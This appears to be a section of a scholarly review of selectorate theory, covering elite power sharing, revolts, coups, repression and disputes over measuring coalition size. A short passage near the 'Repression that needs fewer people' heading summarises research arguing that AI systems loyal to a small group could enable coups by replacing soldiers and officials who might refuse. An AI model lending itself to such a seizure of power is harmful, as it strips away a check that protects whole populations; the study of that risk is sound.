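Olson's autocrat gains from promising to leave people most of what they produce, but nobody can make him keep the promise. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, studies whether an elite with the same problem could solve it by admitting more members.

In the model, only the *E* members of the elite have secure property. They can divide the outsiders' resources among themselves or put those resources into a public good. Suppose each unit put into the public good gives every person a benefit of *a*. If the elite divides that unit instead, each member gets 1/*E*. The elite therefore does at least as well by providing the public good when *E* is at least 1/*a*. This is essentially the selectorate threshold again, since it takes 1/*a* units of resources to give everyone one unit of benefit.

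Langtry adds that outsiders will put effort into production only if they expect public goods in return. A small elite cannot credibly promise these, because everyone can see that it will prefer to steal once the outsiders have produced something. The elite can make the promise credible by giving secure property to more people, until it has exactly 1/a members and no longer gains from stealing.

Suppose there are 1,000 people and a = 0.02, so the threshold is 50. Each outsider holds one unit of raw materials that the elite can seize in any case, and would produce F more units if they expected public goods. If an elite of 20 steals, each member gets 980/20, or 49. If it grows to 50 and provides the public good, each member gets 950 × 0.02 × (1 + F), or 19(1 + F). Growing is worthwhile only if F is at least 1.58.

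Smaller elites need a larger prize, F, to gain from growing. F must be at least 0.26 for an elite that starts with 40 members and at least 4.2 for one that starts with 10. More raw materials also make reform less attractive, because the elite can take them without anyone else's effort.

Unlike members of a small coalition in selectorate theory, who resist newcomers, Langtry's elite accepts some dilution of its rewards in exchange for a richer country. But the argument awkwardly assumes that the elite can grant permanent property rights even though it cannot commit to leaving outsiders alone. If it could revoke those rights as easily as it can steal, granting them would reassure nobody. The elite is also not quite a winning coalition, since the model has no challenger and nobody can remove it.

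An elite may instead provide a public good because it values the good. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) works out how much the elite would have to value it. Let α be the value to the elite of one unit of public spending. In the basic model, citizens value that unit equally. The elite can divert tax revenue from public spending, but for each unit it keeps, the country's institutions force it to give citizens σ units. If σ is 0.25, the elite keeps 0.8 of whatever it diverts.

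An elite always provides the public good if α is above 0.8 and never does if α is 0.2 or less. Between those values, the outcome depends on how honestly citizens pay their taxes. Muñoz-Sobrado assumes that citizens give some weight, κ, to what would happen if everyone else reported income the way they do. People with a higher κ hide less income when taxes fund something useful, so providing the public good brings in more revenue.

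If α is 0.6, the elite provides the good once κ reaches about 0.56. At that point, spending on the public good brings in a third more revenue than diverting the money, which exactly offsets the elite's lower benefit per unit (0.6 instead of 0.8). If α is 0.7, a κ of about 0.24 is enough. A modest change in how much the elite values the good can therefore have the same effect as a large change in public morals.

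In this model, the citizens have moral norms and the elite is always selfish. The elite's motive is close to that of Olson's ruler, except that public goods raise revenue by making people more honest as well as by being useful to the elite. The number of people in the elite is not a factor in the model. Muñoz-Sobrado offers the Nordic countries and Botswana as illustrations, but they do not show how large κ is in any real population.

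### Similar coalitions, opposite policies

Hanson and Gallagher object more broadly that selectorate theory ignores what coalition members want. They compare Taiwan after 1949, South and North Korea from the early 1960s, China before and after 1978, and Vietnam after 1986. They argue that small coalitions governed all of these places, and that policies and results differed enormously because the coalitions had different members.

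In North Korea, the coalition was the ruler's family, party elites and military officials. Mao's China relied on party, government and military elites. Both governments brought industry under state control, collectivised farming and favoured heavy industry. Growth was fast at first. North Korea's economy kept pace with South Korea's for years, but in the late 1970s it began a long decline that ended in famine. The regime's later reforms still protected the military and industrial groups it depended on.

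Taiwan and South Korea were also dictatorships, but their rulers had to take account of private business. Relatively apolitical technocrats often represented business interests within the government. Industries that sold abroad needed a stable economy and workers with some education. The governments repressed political opposition, but they also paid for schools and health care as part of an export strategy, and most of the population eventually benefited.

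China after 1978 is the most informative case because policy changed so much under the same party. Deng Xiaoping gave provincial officials a stake in reform through contracts that let provinces and state firms benefit from growth. The party then judged local officials largely by economic growth and foreign investment. Hanson and Gallagher find almost no change in the size of the group that chose the leadership, except that the Politburo's Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine in 2002. In Vietnam, reformers divided provinces in a way that gave them a larger share of the seats on the party's Central Committee. This also enlarged the committee, but Hanson and Gallagher argue that the share of seats mattered, not the committee's size.

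Selectorate theorists could reasonably reply that nobody has measured these coalitions properly. Hanson and Gallagher set the measurement problem aside and say only that the coalitions in Taiwan and South Korea were "arguably" no larger than the communist ones. They also describe the Taiwanese and South Korean coalitions as more diverse, and a ruler who must satisfy businessmen as well as generals may need more people's support.

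But this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the simple model, adding a few dozen industrialists to a coalition of generals and officials would not make a national school system cheaper than private rewards. Langtry reads the Chinese reforms as enlarging the elite, because farmers and rural businesses gained property rights. But those farmers gained no power to remove Deng, so they did not join the winning coalition.

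Outside threats are another possible explanation for why these governments developed, but they explain the desire for growth better than the way each government pursued it. A ruler who could lose the whole country to a stronger neighbour has a particularly urgent encompassing interest, and Hanson and Gallagher accept that insecurity and scarce resources made all of the elites eager to industrialise. But North Korea and Maoist China faced threats too, and they pursued growth very differently.

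Differences other than the coalitions weaken the comparison. Taiwan and South Korea had American aid and protection, while the communist states at first looked to the Soviet Union. Beliefs also changed. In the early 1980s, Deng sent dozens of officials to Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea to see how far China had fallen behind. Some of them may have kept the same goals but changed their minds about how to achieve them. The cases are good evidence that coalition size does not determine policy, but weaker evidence that members' preferences do.

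A small change lets the simple model allow for supporters with different preferences. If supporter i values a public good at vᵢ, buying it lets the leader cut the private rewards she pays by the sum of vᵢ across the coalition, so she buys it if that sum is greater than p. When every vᵢ is 1, the sum is W, as in the original rule.

Suppose the leader with 20 supporters can buy a public good that costs 100, which a challenger would also offer. Nineteen of her supporters value the good at 1, and the twentieth, an exporter, values it at 90. Keeping them all loyal with private rewards alone would now cost 145, while buying the good and adding smaller private rewards would cost 136, so she buys the good. But she would save much more by replacing the exporter with someone who values the good at 1. Private rewards alone would then cost 56, and she would drop the public good.

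In *Mechanism Design by a Politician*, Valvassori Bolgȇ (2026) gets a similar result for a proposer who needs a fixed number of votes. The proposer does best by recruiting the people who value the public good least if rejecting the proposal would leave them with plenty of it, and those who value it most if rejection would leave them with very little.

A supporter's wishes therefore matter most when the leader cannot easily do without that person. North Korea and Maoist China had eliminated independent bases of power, so nearly everyone the leader relied on held a post he could give to somebody else. The rulers of Taiwan and South Korea could also replace ministers, but they could not so easily replace the private firms their export plans depended on.

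## When does a small coalition pay for coercion?

Rulers with small coalitions pay for plenty of riot police and censors, but a leader in the basic selectorate model would have no use for either. People outside the selectorate cannot threaten her in that model. The most they can do is work less when she taxes them too heavily, which somewhat reduces her revenue. To explain the spending on coercion, the model must include a population that can revolt and supporters who can take power by force.

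### What a feared revolt changes

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary who promises to overthrow the system and govern with a coalition of half the population. Whether people follow him depends partly on what the current leader provides. Public goods make life under her more bearable, but some, which political scientists call coordination goods, also help people organise against her. A free press lets people learn that others share their anger, and the right to assemble lets them act on it together.

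In the model, a revolt succeeds with probability ρ(g), which rises with the amount of public goods, g. Let V(g) be what a citizen can expect from the present leader's public goods from now on, B what he would get if the revolution succeeded, and k the cost of taking part. If the revolt fails, he still has the public goods but has paid k for nothing. He therefore stays at home as long as

ρ(g) × (B − V(g)) ≤ k

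More public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed but reduce what people gain from it, so the temptation to revolt is greatest when the level of public goods is intermediate.

Suppose B is 100, V(g) equals g, the chance of success is g percent, and a rebel gives up 16 by taking part. When g is 50, a rebel has a 50 percent chance of gaining 50, which is worth 25, so people revolt. The leader can prevent this by raising g to 80, which gives a rebel an 80 percent chance of gaining 20, or by cutting g to 20, which gives a rebel a 20 percent chance of gaining 80. Either chance is worth only 16, so taking part no longer leaves a rebel better off.

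A leader with very few supporters would provide less than 20 in public goods anyway, and one with very many would provide more than 80, so neither has to change anything. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own numerical illustration, leaders with coalitions of between 39 and 662 people are in danger of revolt. Within that range, leaders with up to 494 supporters respond by cutting public goods, and those with more increase them.

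Cutting public goods costs a leader more when her coalition is larger, because she has to compensate each supporter with private rewards. But supporters who depend more on private rewards are also more loyal, so she can keep more of the budget.

The condition treats potential rebels as if they decided together, but each would be tempted to leave the fighting to the others, like the farmers in Olson's account. That temptation probably makes revolts rarer than the formula implies. It also gives a ruler more reason to attack the means of organising, since discontented people who cannot coordinate pose little threat.

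### Why oil pays for repression

Suppressing coordination goods damages the economy as well as the opposition, because traders need news, transport and ways to reach one another just as protesters do. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010) that this damage matters more to some rulers than to others, depending on where their revenue comes from. Suppose two rulers each take in 1,000 a year, and that closing newspapers and restricting travel would cut production by a fifth. A ruler who gets all her revenue from taxing production would lose 200, while one who gets 900 from an oil field and 100 from taxes would lose only 20.

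Oil also makes a revolution more attractive. When the coalition is small, the leader and her supporters keep most of the oil money, but a democratic government would spend much of it on public goods. Suppose an oil discovery raises B in the earlier example from 100 to 116. To prevent a revolt, the leader now has to cut g to 16 instead of 20, or raise it to 100 instead of 80. She has to repress people only slightly more, but buying them off has become much more expensive.

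Foreign aid works in the same way in the theory, although donors could change this by attaching conditions to the aid and enforcing them.

A ruler who depends on taxes has better reasons to make concessions, but the concessions create new problems. A freer press helps the next group of rebels organise, so she may have to concede more later. She also has to satisfy both ordinary people, who want public goods, and a small coalition that would rather have private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that she can resolve this conflict by enlarging the coalition, because her supporters will then want more of what the public wants.

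*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) summarises a different reason for sharing power, given by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. An elite facing mass protests can promise generous policies, but it can withdraw them once the protests end. Giving the masses the vote makes the promise credible because they can then set policy even when they cannot threaten a revolution.

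Evidence on how long leaders last partly supports the argument about revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured the threat of revolt by the change over three years in demonstrations, riots, strikes and revolutions. A one-standard-deviation increase raised a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by about 20 to 30 percent in most versions of the test, but made no detectable difference to leaders with large coalitions. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halved the small-coalition leader's risk, and the same amount of oil revenue reduced it by about a fifth. But when they included oil and aid together, neither estimate was statistically significant, so the evidence on aid is weak.

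Longer tenure alone does not show how these rulers survived. In separate tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when governments faced revolutionary pressure, those with oil or aid money cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without such money provided more public goods and democratised.

In the work on leaders' tenure, an index of torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment did not predict how long leaders lasted. This is weak evidence that repression fails to keep leaders in office, because they may use it most when they are already in danger, and a police force that everyone fears may seldom have to hurt anyone.

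### Coups call for the opposite response

A leader who fears a coup has reason to make her coalition smaller. A purge removes the supporters she suspects and frees money to pay the others more. But she has to carry it out without warning, because any supporter who expected to be purged would desert her first.

On 22 July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein gathered the country's leading officials and announced that he had discovered a plot, which he had probably invented. He read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one at a time, and guards removed those who would not leave. The regime later executed 22 of them. The officials who remained cheered when they realised they had survived, and Saddam distributed a video of the meeting throughout Iraq.

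Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) modeled coups, revolts and purges together. They tested the model's main predictions in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), using 7,269 country-years from 162 countries. The predictions are difficult to test because revolts and coups that leaders prevent never appear in the records. They therefore first estimated how likely a revolution, a coup or a change of leader was in each country and year, based on protests, economic conditions, population, the size of the coalition, and the leader's age, health and time in office. They then examined whether these risks predicted how the coalition changed over three years.

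Their measure of coalition size is an index from 0 to 1, built mainly from expert ratings. A country scores higher if its election authority and opposition parties are independent and if new parties can form easily. It scores lower if power passes within a family, an army or a single party.

Coalitions tended to grow when the estimated risk of revolution was high and to shrink when the estimated risk of a coup was high. In the simplest model that uses these risks, a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of revolution went with an increase of about 0.014 in the coalition-size index, and an equal rise in the risk of a coup went with a fall of about 0.039. In a more flexible model that let the effects vary with coalition size, the risk of revolution enlarged small and medium-sized coalitions, the risk of a coup shrank medium-sized ones, and the largest coalitions were stable.

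Actual revolutions had no consistent effect on the coalition's size. Actual coups reduced it by about 5 percent of the scale in the simple version of the analysis but had no overall effect in the flexible one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders respond mainly to the threats they foresee. They also found that among leaders who kept office, those at higher risk had made larger changes to their institutions, while among leaders who fell, the size of the changes varied little with risk.

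But the estimates of risk are poor. Leaving aside fixed differences between countries, the models explain less than a tenth of the variation in when coups and revolutions occur. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect this, since leaders should prevent the events that are easiest to predict. They may be right, but a model that measured risk badly would produce the same result.

The index of coalition size is also a problem, because it falls when a ruler bans an opposition party, even if she needs as many supporters as before. Some apparent declines in coalition size may therefore reflect repression of people who were never in the coalition.

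### Guards who could take the palace

A leader who chooses force needs people who will use it. Unarmed crowds can rarely defeat a modern army, so a revolt usually succeeds only if the leader's forces stand aside. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) argue in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* that supporters will violently suppress a revolt if they expect a long stream of rewards afterwards, which a leader who may soon die cannot offer.

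Let h be the chance that the leader lives to the next period. If she lives, a loyal supporter keeps his place. If she dies, he has only a W/S chance of a place under her successor. His overall chance of keeping it is

h + (1 − h) × W/S

If W/S is 0.1, a supporter of a healthy leader (h = 0.98) will almost certainly keep his place. If h falls to 0.3, his chance of keeping it drops to 0.37, and he has much less reason to fire on a crowd. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when their supporters let mass uprisings succeed.

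Robert Mugabe wrecked Zimbabwe's economy but kept the army loyal, and he stayed in office for 37 years. His supporters turned on him because his health was failing and they feared his wife would succeed him.

Even a healthy leader who pays well faces the guardianship dilemma: forces strong enough to protect her are also strong enough to remove her. In the basic selectorate model, supporters can only switch to a challenger, and Meng and colleagues note that the rewards they receive in one round give them no power over the leader in the next. A general, by contrast, can use his troops to punish a leader who breaks her promises, which makes those promises more believable, but he can also use them to take everything for himself.

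Meng and colleagues quote the political scientist Milan Svolik, who argues that in a dictatorship no independent body can enforce agreements among the powerful, and violence is always available as the final way to settle a dispute.

Suppose a general has a 10 percent chance of seizing a budget of 1,000 if he tries, and will be left with nothing if he fails. The leader has to pay him at least 100 to keep him loyal. In the earlier example, the leader needed to pay each of her 20 unarmed supporters only 2.8. If the leader buys the general better weapons and his chance of success rises to 20 percent, she has to pay him at least 200, plus the cost of the weapons.

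She could save money by dividing the force. If two rival commanders watch each other and each has only a 2 percent chance of success, she can keep both loyal for a total of 40. But commanders who distrust each other may cooperate badly against a revolt.

In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that autocrats who mainly fear a coup divide their security services and recruit from narrow groups, while those who mainly fear the population build more unified services and recruit more widely. Divided, narrowly recruited services gather less information about what ordinary people are doing and tend to use more violence.

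McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that strong armies are less dangerous to rulers than the usual account implies. Officers who overthrow a government also have to defeat its enemies, so a serious threat can keep them loyal. Coups become more likely when rulers and officers disagree about how serious the threat is.

This reasoning is most convincing when the enemy would fight whoever held power. If a crowd mainly wants the leader gone, officers may be able to calm it by removing her. In 2019, insiders deposed Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria and Omar al-Bashir of Sudan after weeks of mass protests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret both removals as attempts by the coalition to keep its access to power.

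A leader may also decide that secure rule requires giving up too much. Meng and colleagues describe a model by their co-author Jack Paine in which a ruler could stay in office permanently by sharing enough power with a strong rival. She may still refuse, because sharing would leave her with little to enjoy. By keeping the rival weak, she can put off the conflict for years and take most of the budget in the meantime. Selectorate theory normally assumes that leaders put survival first, so it would not account for this reason for paying for repression.

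### Clinics and prisons together

The model of revolt treats all public goods as a single quantity, so a ruler who closes newspapers also has to provide less health care and schooling. Gallagher and Hanson object that many authoritarian governments restrict the freedoms that help people organise while improving these services, as Taiwan and South Korea did.

Between 1997 and 2001, state-owned enterprises in China dismissed over 30 million people. Many observers expected serious unrest because these workers were losing lifetime employment and generous benefits. Strikes and demonstrations did follow, but only a handful united workers from different workplaces, and none crossed regional boundaries. The authorities often paid strikers the wages and pensions they were owed but arrested their leaders. The government also expanded unemployment insurance, pensions and a minimum-income guarantee.

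Separating the two kinds of public goods changes the model's prediction. Suppose the chance that a revolt succeeds depends only on coordination goods, c, and that people's welfare under the present leader depends only on services, e. With the numbers used earlier, people stay at home if

(c/100) × (100 − e) ≤ 16

A leader who provides 50 of each faces a revolt. She can prevent it by cutting coordination goods to 32 and leaving services at 50. She can also keep coordination goods at 50 and raise services to 68, or cut coordination goods to 40 and raise services to 60. If she had to change both together, as in the original model, she would have to cut both to 20 or raise both to 80.

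The prediction about censorship still largely holds, since a threatened ruler with a small coalition still gains from making it harder for people to organise. But the model no longer implies that she will neglect schools and clinics, and she may provide more of them because she is threatened. Bueno de Mesquita himself made a similar distinction in an article with George Downs, which Gallagher and Hanson cite. It describes autocracies that invest in education and infrastructure but restrict political rights, press freedom and access to higher education.

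These goods are hard to separate completely. A phone network helps both businesses and protesters, and a university trains engineers who may also read political philosophy. A ruler who has to shut down the network to stop a protest therefore gives up more output than one who can find and block only the political messages.

### Repression that needs fewer people

Automation could make this kind of selective control cheaper. It might also weaken the guardianship dilemma, because software can do some of the work of informers, censors and police. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that people who wanted to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. It argues that this check would disappear if AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials and were loyal to one person or a small group.

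Surveillance and automated enforcement would affect the model differently. Surveillance makes a revolt less likely to succeed. If it halved the chance of success in the last example, the leader who provides 50 of each kind of good would no longer face a revolt and would not need to concede anything.

Automated enforcement would reduce W only if it replaced people whose support the leader needed. A single police officer is easy to replace, so automating his job leaves W unchanged. But a leader may depend on thousands of officers not refusing orders all at once, and she would no longer depend on them if machines could do their work. Machines that replaced a general's troops would also reduce what the leader had to pay him to stay loyal.

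People still have to build, maintain and update the machines. Suppose five engineers replace a hundred commanders, and any one of the five could turn the system against the leader. The leader would have fewer people to keep loyal, but each might be able to demand as much as the general with a 10 percent chance of seizing the budget. Automation removes the guardianship dilemma only if the systems reliably obey the leader and the people who maintain them cannot secretly change whom they obey.

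Some of the most direct evidence on automated surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

This finding supports the claim that surveillance helps a government prevent protest, but it is not evidence that China's leaders now need fewer supporters. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but people still have to decide what to do about him and arrest him. The study also concerns purchases by local governments, whereas the people best placed to remove China's national leaders are senior party officials and military commanders. Even if a city needed fewer police after installing cameras, the national leadership would have to keep just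 as many of those officials and commanders loyal.

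## What does the evidence from states show?

Testing selectorate theory across countries requires an estimate of the size of each country's winning coalition (W). Outsiders can rarely tell how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, so researchers have inferred W from a country's institutions. Much of the dispute over the theory is about how they made that inference.

### How the theorists measured W and S

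For their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measured coalition size (W) and the selectorate (S) using codes that other political scientists had already assigned to regimes. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes the method. A country gets one point for each of four conditions it meets: its government is not military; its chief executive neither inherited the post nor won it in a rigged, unopposed election; recruitment to that post is open enough; and its party system is competitive. W is the total divided by four, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S comes from a single code for how the country selects its legislature and can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

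Neither figure is a count of people. A civilian government that meets none of the other conditions gets a W of 0.25, whether its leader depends on twelve people or twelve thousand. The theorists called the measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory.

A winning coalition is part of the selectorate, so W should never be larger than S. But Bormann and colleagues found that it is larger in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations, each covering one country in one year. The loyalty norm (W/S) is also undefined where S is 0, so the theorists had to adjust the formula. Gallagher and Hanson criticised them for giving no theoretical reason for the adjustment.

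After that adjustment, W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so the book's data could not test them separately. This is a serious loss because the two have different roles in the theory.

The theorists tested coalition size (W) and its ratio to the selectorate (W/S) against outcomes including taxation, income, growth, literacy, life expectancy, corruption and war. They reported that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 percent fall in adult illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy. Their most ambitious claim was that coalition size explained such differences better than democracy did, which would make it the feature of democracy that produces them.

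Some of the tests were close to circular. The book counts political rights and civil liberties as public goods, but its measure of W gives a point for competitive parties. A country that allows opposition parties to compete will almost inevitably score well on political rights, whatever its leader's reasons for spending money. Results on vaccination or drinking water are more informative because the measure of W includes neither.

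### What went wrong with the control for democracy

The theorists built W mostly from components of Polity, a project whose scores are a standard measure of democracy. W and democracy had a correlation of about 0.8, so a critic could say that W was only a rough democracy score. The usual answer is to put both variables into the same regression, which estimates how the outcome changes with W among equally democratic countries.

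The theorists instead used a procedure called residualisation. They predicted each country's democracy score from its W and S, then replaced the score in the main regression with the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, proved that this gives W the same coefficient as leaving democracy out of the regression.

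An artificial example shows why. Suppose that public spending, y, depends only on democracy, d, with y = 10d, and that coalition size has no effect on it. Suppose also that more democratic countries tend to have larger coalitions, so that d = W + ν, where ν is the residual. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = 10W + 10ν

A regression of spending on W and ν will report a coefficient of 10 for W, although changing W alone would do nothing.

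In general, let β_w and β_d be the true effects of W and democracy, and let γ be the amount by which democracy rises with each unit of W. The coefficient that residualisation gives W is then

β_w + γβ_d

The democracy residual, ν, is uncorrelated with W by construction, so dropping it from the regression leaves the coefficient on W unchanged. Clarke and Stone checked this with the book's own data by regressing spending on W with and without the residual. The coefficient on W was 7.76 both times.

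In a longer draft with the same title, Clarke and Stone (2006) explain the error. W, democracy and spending vary together to some extent. An ordinary regression does not use this shared variation to estimate the separate effect of W or democracy, but residualisation assigns all of it to W. That inflates W's coefficient when democracy and spending move together, and makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

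Clarke and Stone used the theorists' published data and code to rerun the regressions with the actual variables. The coefficients below are for government spending as a percentage of GDP, across 2,373 observations.

| Variable | With residuals, as published | With the actual variables |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition size (W) | 2.32 | −4.47 |
| Selectorate size (S) | 3.10 | 4.35 |
| Democracy | 2.83 | 2.83 |
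| Income (logarithm) | 1.07 | 1.07 |

W runs from 0 to 1, so the published figure means that governments with the largest coalitions spent 2.32 percent of GDP more than those with the smallest. In the corrected regression, they spent 4.47 percent of GDP less. Both figures are statistically significant.

Under either version of the theory, spending should fall as S rises with W held fixed, but the coefficient on S is positive and significant in both columns.

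Income, like democracy, contributed to the reversal, because the theorists had residualised both. From a similar regression on national savings, Clarke and Stone report that a one-unit increase in W is associated with 1.01 more units of democracy and 3.69 more units of log income. Applied to the spending figures, those slopes give a bias of about 2.9 from democracy and 3.9 from income, which add up to almost exactly the gap between −4.47 and 2.32. Restoring democracy alone would have left W with a coefficient of about −0.5, and restoring income as well lowered it to −4.47.

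This matters because the case for holding income constant is debatable. According to the theory, large coalitions make countries richer. If that is right, comparing only countries with equal incomes leaves out part of the coalition's effect. But if countries grow rich for other reasons and then acquire large coalitions, leaving income out of the regression overstates the effect of W. The regression can't show which of these is happening.

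The theorists defended residualisation by saying, in a private communication that Clarke and Stone report, that democracy was itself a function of W. This argument has some merit, since a leader who needs many supporters may bring about free courts and a free press to keep them. A regression that leaves out democracy would then measure the total effect of W, including the part that works through those institutions. But the theorists had claimed an effect of W independent of democracy, which such a regression cannot show.

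Clarke and Stone repeated the exercise for all 70 coefficients in the book's two central empirical chapters. Twenty-eight lost statistical significance, and five more became significant in the opposite direction. Residualisation had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. They estimate that the reported effect on life expectancy was more than four times too large, which reduces it from 13.5 years to less than 3.4, and that the effect on illiteracy was about three times too large.

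Thirty-seven coefficients still survived, though many were much smaller. In a few cases, including trade and measles immunity, the faulty method had understated the support for the theory. But the results that failed included those for government spending, economic growth and civil liberties, which the theorists had considered among their most important.

The corrected estimates are not very stable either. Democracy is associated with lower spending (−9.03) when the only other variable is W, but with higher spending (2.83) once selectorate size, population and income are included. By the formula above, adding the actual democracy score to the simpler regression would give W a coefficient of about 17. Clarke and Stone ran diagnostic tests and concluded that the overlap between W and democracy was not a problem. Even so, the estimate for W can move from about 17 to −4.47 depending on the control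 variables, so it is weak evidence for any particular effect, including a negative one.

They also tried a measure of W/S drawn from work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Two of the results supported the theory, 17 were insignificant and ten contradicted it. But Powell's book, *Elections as Instruments of Democracy* (2000), is about democracies, so this check has little bearing on how a junta differs from an electorate.

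### The theorists' reply

The theorists, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualisation but rejected the conclusion that coalition size does not predict what governments provide. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size was statistically significant and in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

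Both sides' results can be correct because they tested different questions. Clarke and Stone held the whole democracy score constant. Since W shares most of its components with that score, two countries with the same score can differ in W only in limited ways, such as whether one has a military government. Their test could therefore easily miss a real effect of coalition size. Morrow and colleagues separated the components of W from the other features of democracy and tested which predicted more.

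The second approach compares the two sets of institutions more fairly. It shows that competitive parties, open recruitment and civilian rule together predict public goods better than other democratic institutions do, but it doesn't establish that they work by increasing the number of people a leader must satisfy. Competitive parties might improve clinics by exposing bad ones or by giving voters a choice of competent ministers, even if W stayed the same.

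The count of 28 out of 31 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Countries with high literacy usually have long schooling and low infant mortality too, so a favorable result on one of these outcomes makes favorable results on the others likely. The observations are not independent either, because most countries keep much the same institutions from year to year. Thousands of country-years therefore contain far fewer separate cases of a coalition growing or shrinking.

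### Later measures of coalition size

Changing the control variables does not improve the measure of W. *Survival and Accountability* (Ryan Kennedy, 2009) criticizes the indicators more generally, and Bormann and colleagues tried to replace them with actual population shares. They used a data set that records which of a country's ethnic groups have access to power. In their version, W is the share of the population that belongs to groups represented in the executive, and S is the share that does not belong to groups suffering political discrimination. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, and W can no longer exceed S.

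Bormann and colleagues used their measures to test selectorate theory's claim that regimes with small coalitions receive more foreign aid, and considered the measures a valid alternative. But belonging to the same ethnic group as a minister does not make a person essential to the ruler. If a group with 60 percent of the population holds every cabinet post, this method sets W at 60 percent, even if the ruler needs the support of only a dozen generals from that group to stay in power.

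*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) still bases its measure only on institutions but uses richer data. The data come from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts about the political institutions of nearly every country from 1789 onward. The index, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also used to study coups and revolts, has one component for the election authority, two for parties and one for closed succession.

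Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the components on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then take the mean of the four and stretch the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

W = (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

where w is a country's mean score in a given year. The index takes thousands of values instead of five. For closed succession they look at rule by a family, an army and a single party and use whichever is strongest, so a hereditary monarchy does not get a better score for keeping its generals out of politics.

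Averaging lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another. Suppose a country scores 2 for its election authority and 1 for each of the two measures of parties, but −2 because a single family controls the succession. Its mean is 0.5, which is above average. But how many supporters its ruler needs depends on whether the family or the parliament actually decides who governs, which the average does not measure.

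Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the index with eight widely used measures of regime type, testing how closely each fitted the data for 30 measures of what governments provide. They used the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model on how likely it makes the observed data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. They also used the Vuong test, which checks whether one model fits significantly better than another when neither is a special case of the other.

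The new index generally performed better, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. The result for non-democracies is the most useful, because a measure that merely separated democracies from dictatorships would explain little about differences among dictatorships.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) also examines the leader's time in office. It finds that the longer a leader stays, the more public goods and freedoms decline and the larger the share of supporters' benefits that comes from private rewards. These changes were smaller than those associated with coalition size. This is some evidence against the idea that coalition size matters only because leaders with small coalitions last longer and grow complacent.

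*Who Rules?* (2025) tests whether the size and social diversity of regimes' support coalitions affected how long the regimes lasted between 1789 and 2020. A V-Dem policy brief summarises its argument as being that both matter. The study measures size and composition separately, but because its outcome is survival, it does not show which kinds of coalition provide public goods such as clinics. Its support coalition is also broader than W, since it includes the groups that back a regime and help keep it in power, and a ruler might survive without some of them.

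### Why a better fit does not establish a cause

Coalition size can predict public goods very well without causing them. Educated and healthy people may be better at demanding a say in government, in which case public goods would lead to large coalitions. A history of trade or a long peace might also produce both.

The theory itself gives a reason to expect this difficulty. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders change the size of their coalitions in response to feared revolutions and coups, so the threats a leader faces may affect both coalition size and spending. A ruler who fears hungry crowds may subsidise bread and also admit more people to her coalition, and a researcher running a regression could easily mistake the larger coalition for the cause of the subsidy.

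A better fit also doesn't show whether coalition size or something else in the indicator explains the result. If the new index outperforms eight rivals, that is a good reason to use it for prediction. But it may predict better because it measures the number of essential supporters more accurately, or because independent election authorities and opposition parties improve the provision of public goods regardless of coalition size.

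The ideal experiment would change the number of people a leader needs in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to what those places spend. Nobody can run that experiment on a dictatorship, but some elections come closer to it because a technical change or a new law has altered whose votes count.

### Electronic voting in Brazil

Such a change happened in Brazil in the 1990s. Every adult could already vote, but the paper ballot for the state legislature was hard to use because it had only written instructions and voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the legislature, as well as candidates for four other offices. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials discarded many ballots because they were blank or wrongly completed.

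The electoral authority introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's, mainly to make counting faster and cheaper. A voter typed in a number and saw the candidate's photograph before confirming. If no candidate had that number, the screen showed a warning. The machine helped people who struggled with the paper ballot to cast valid votes.

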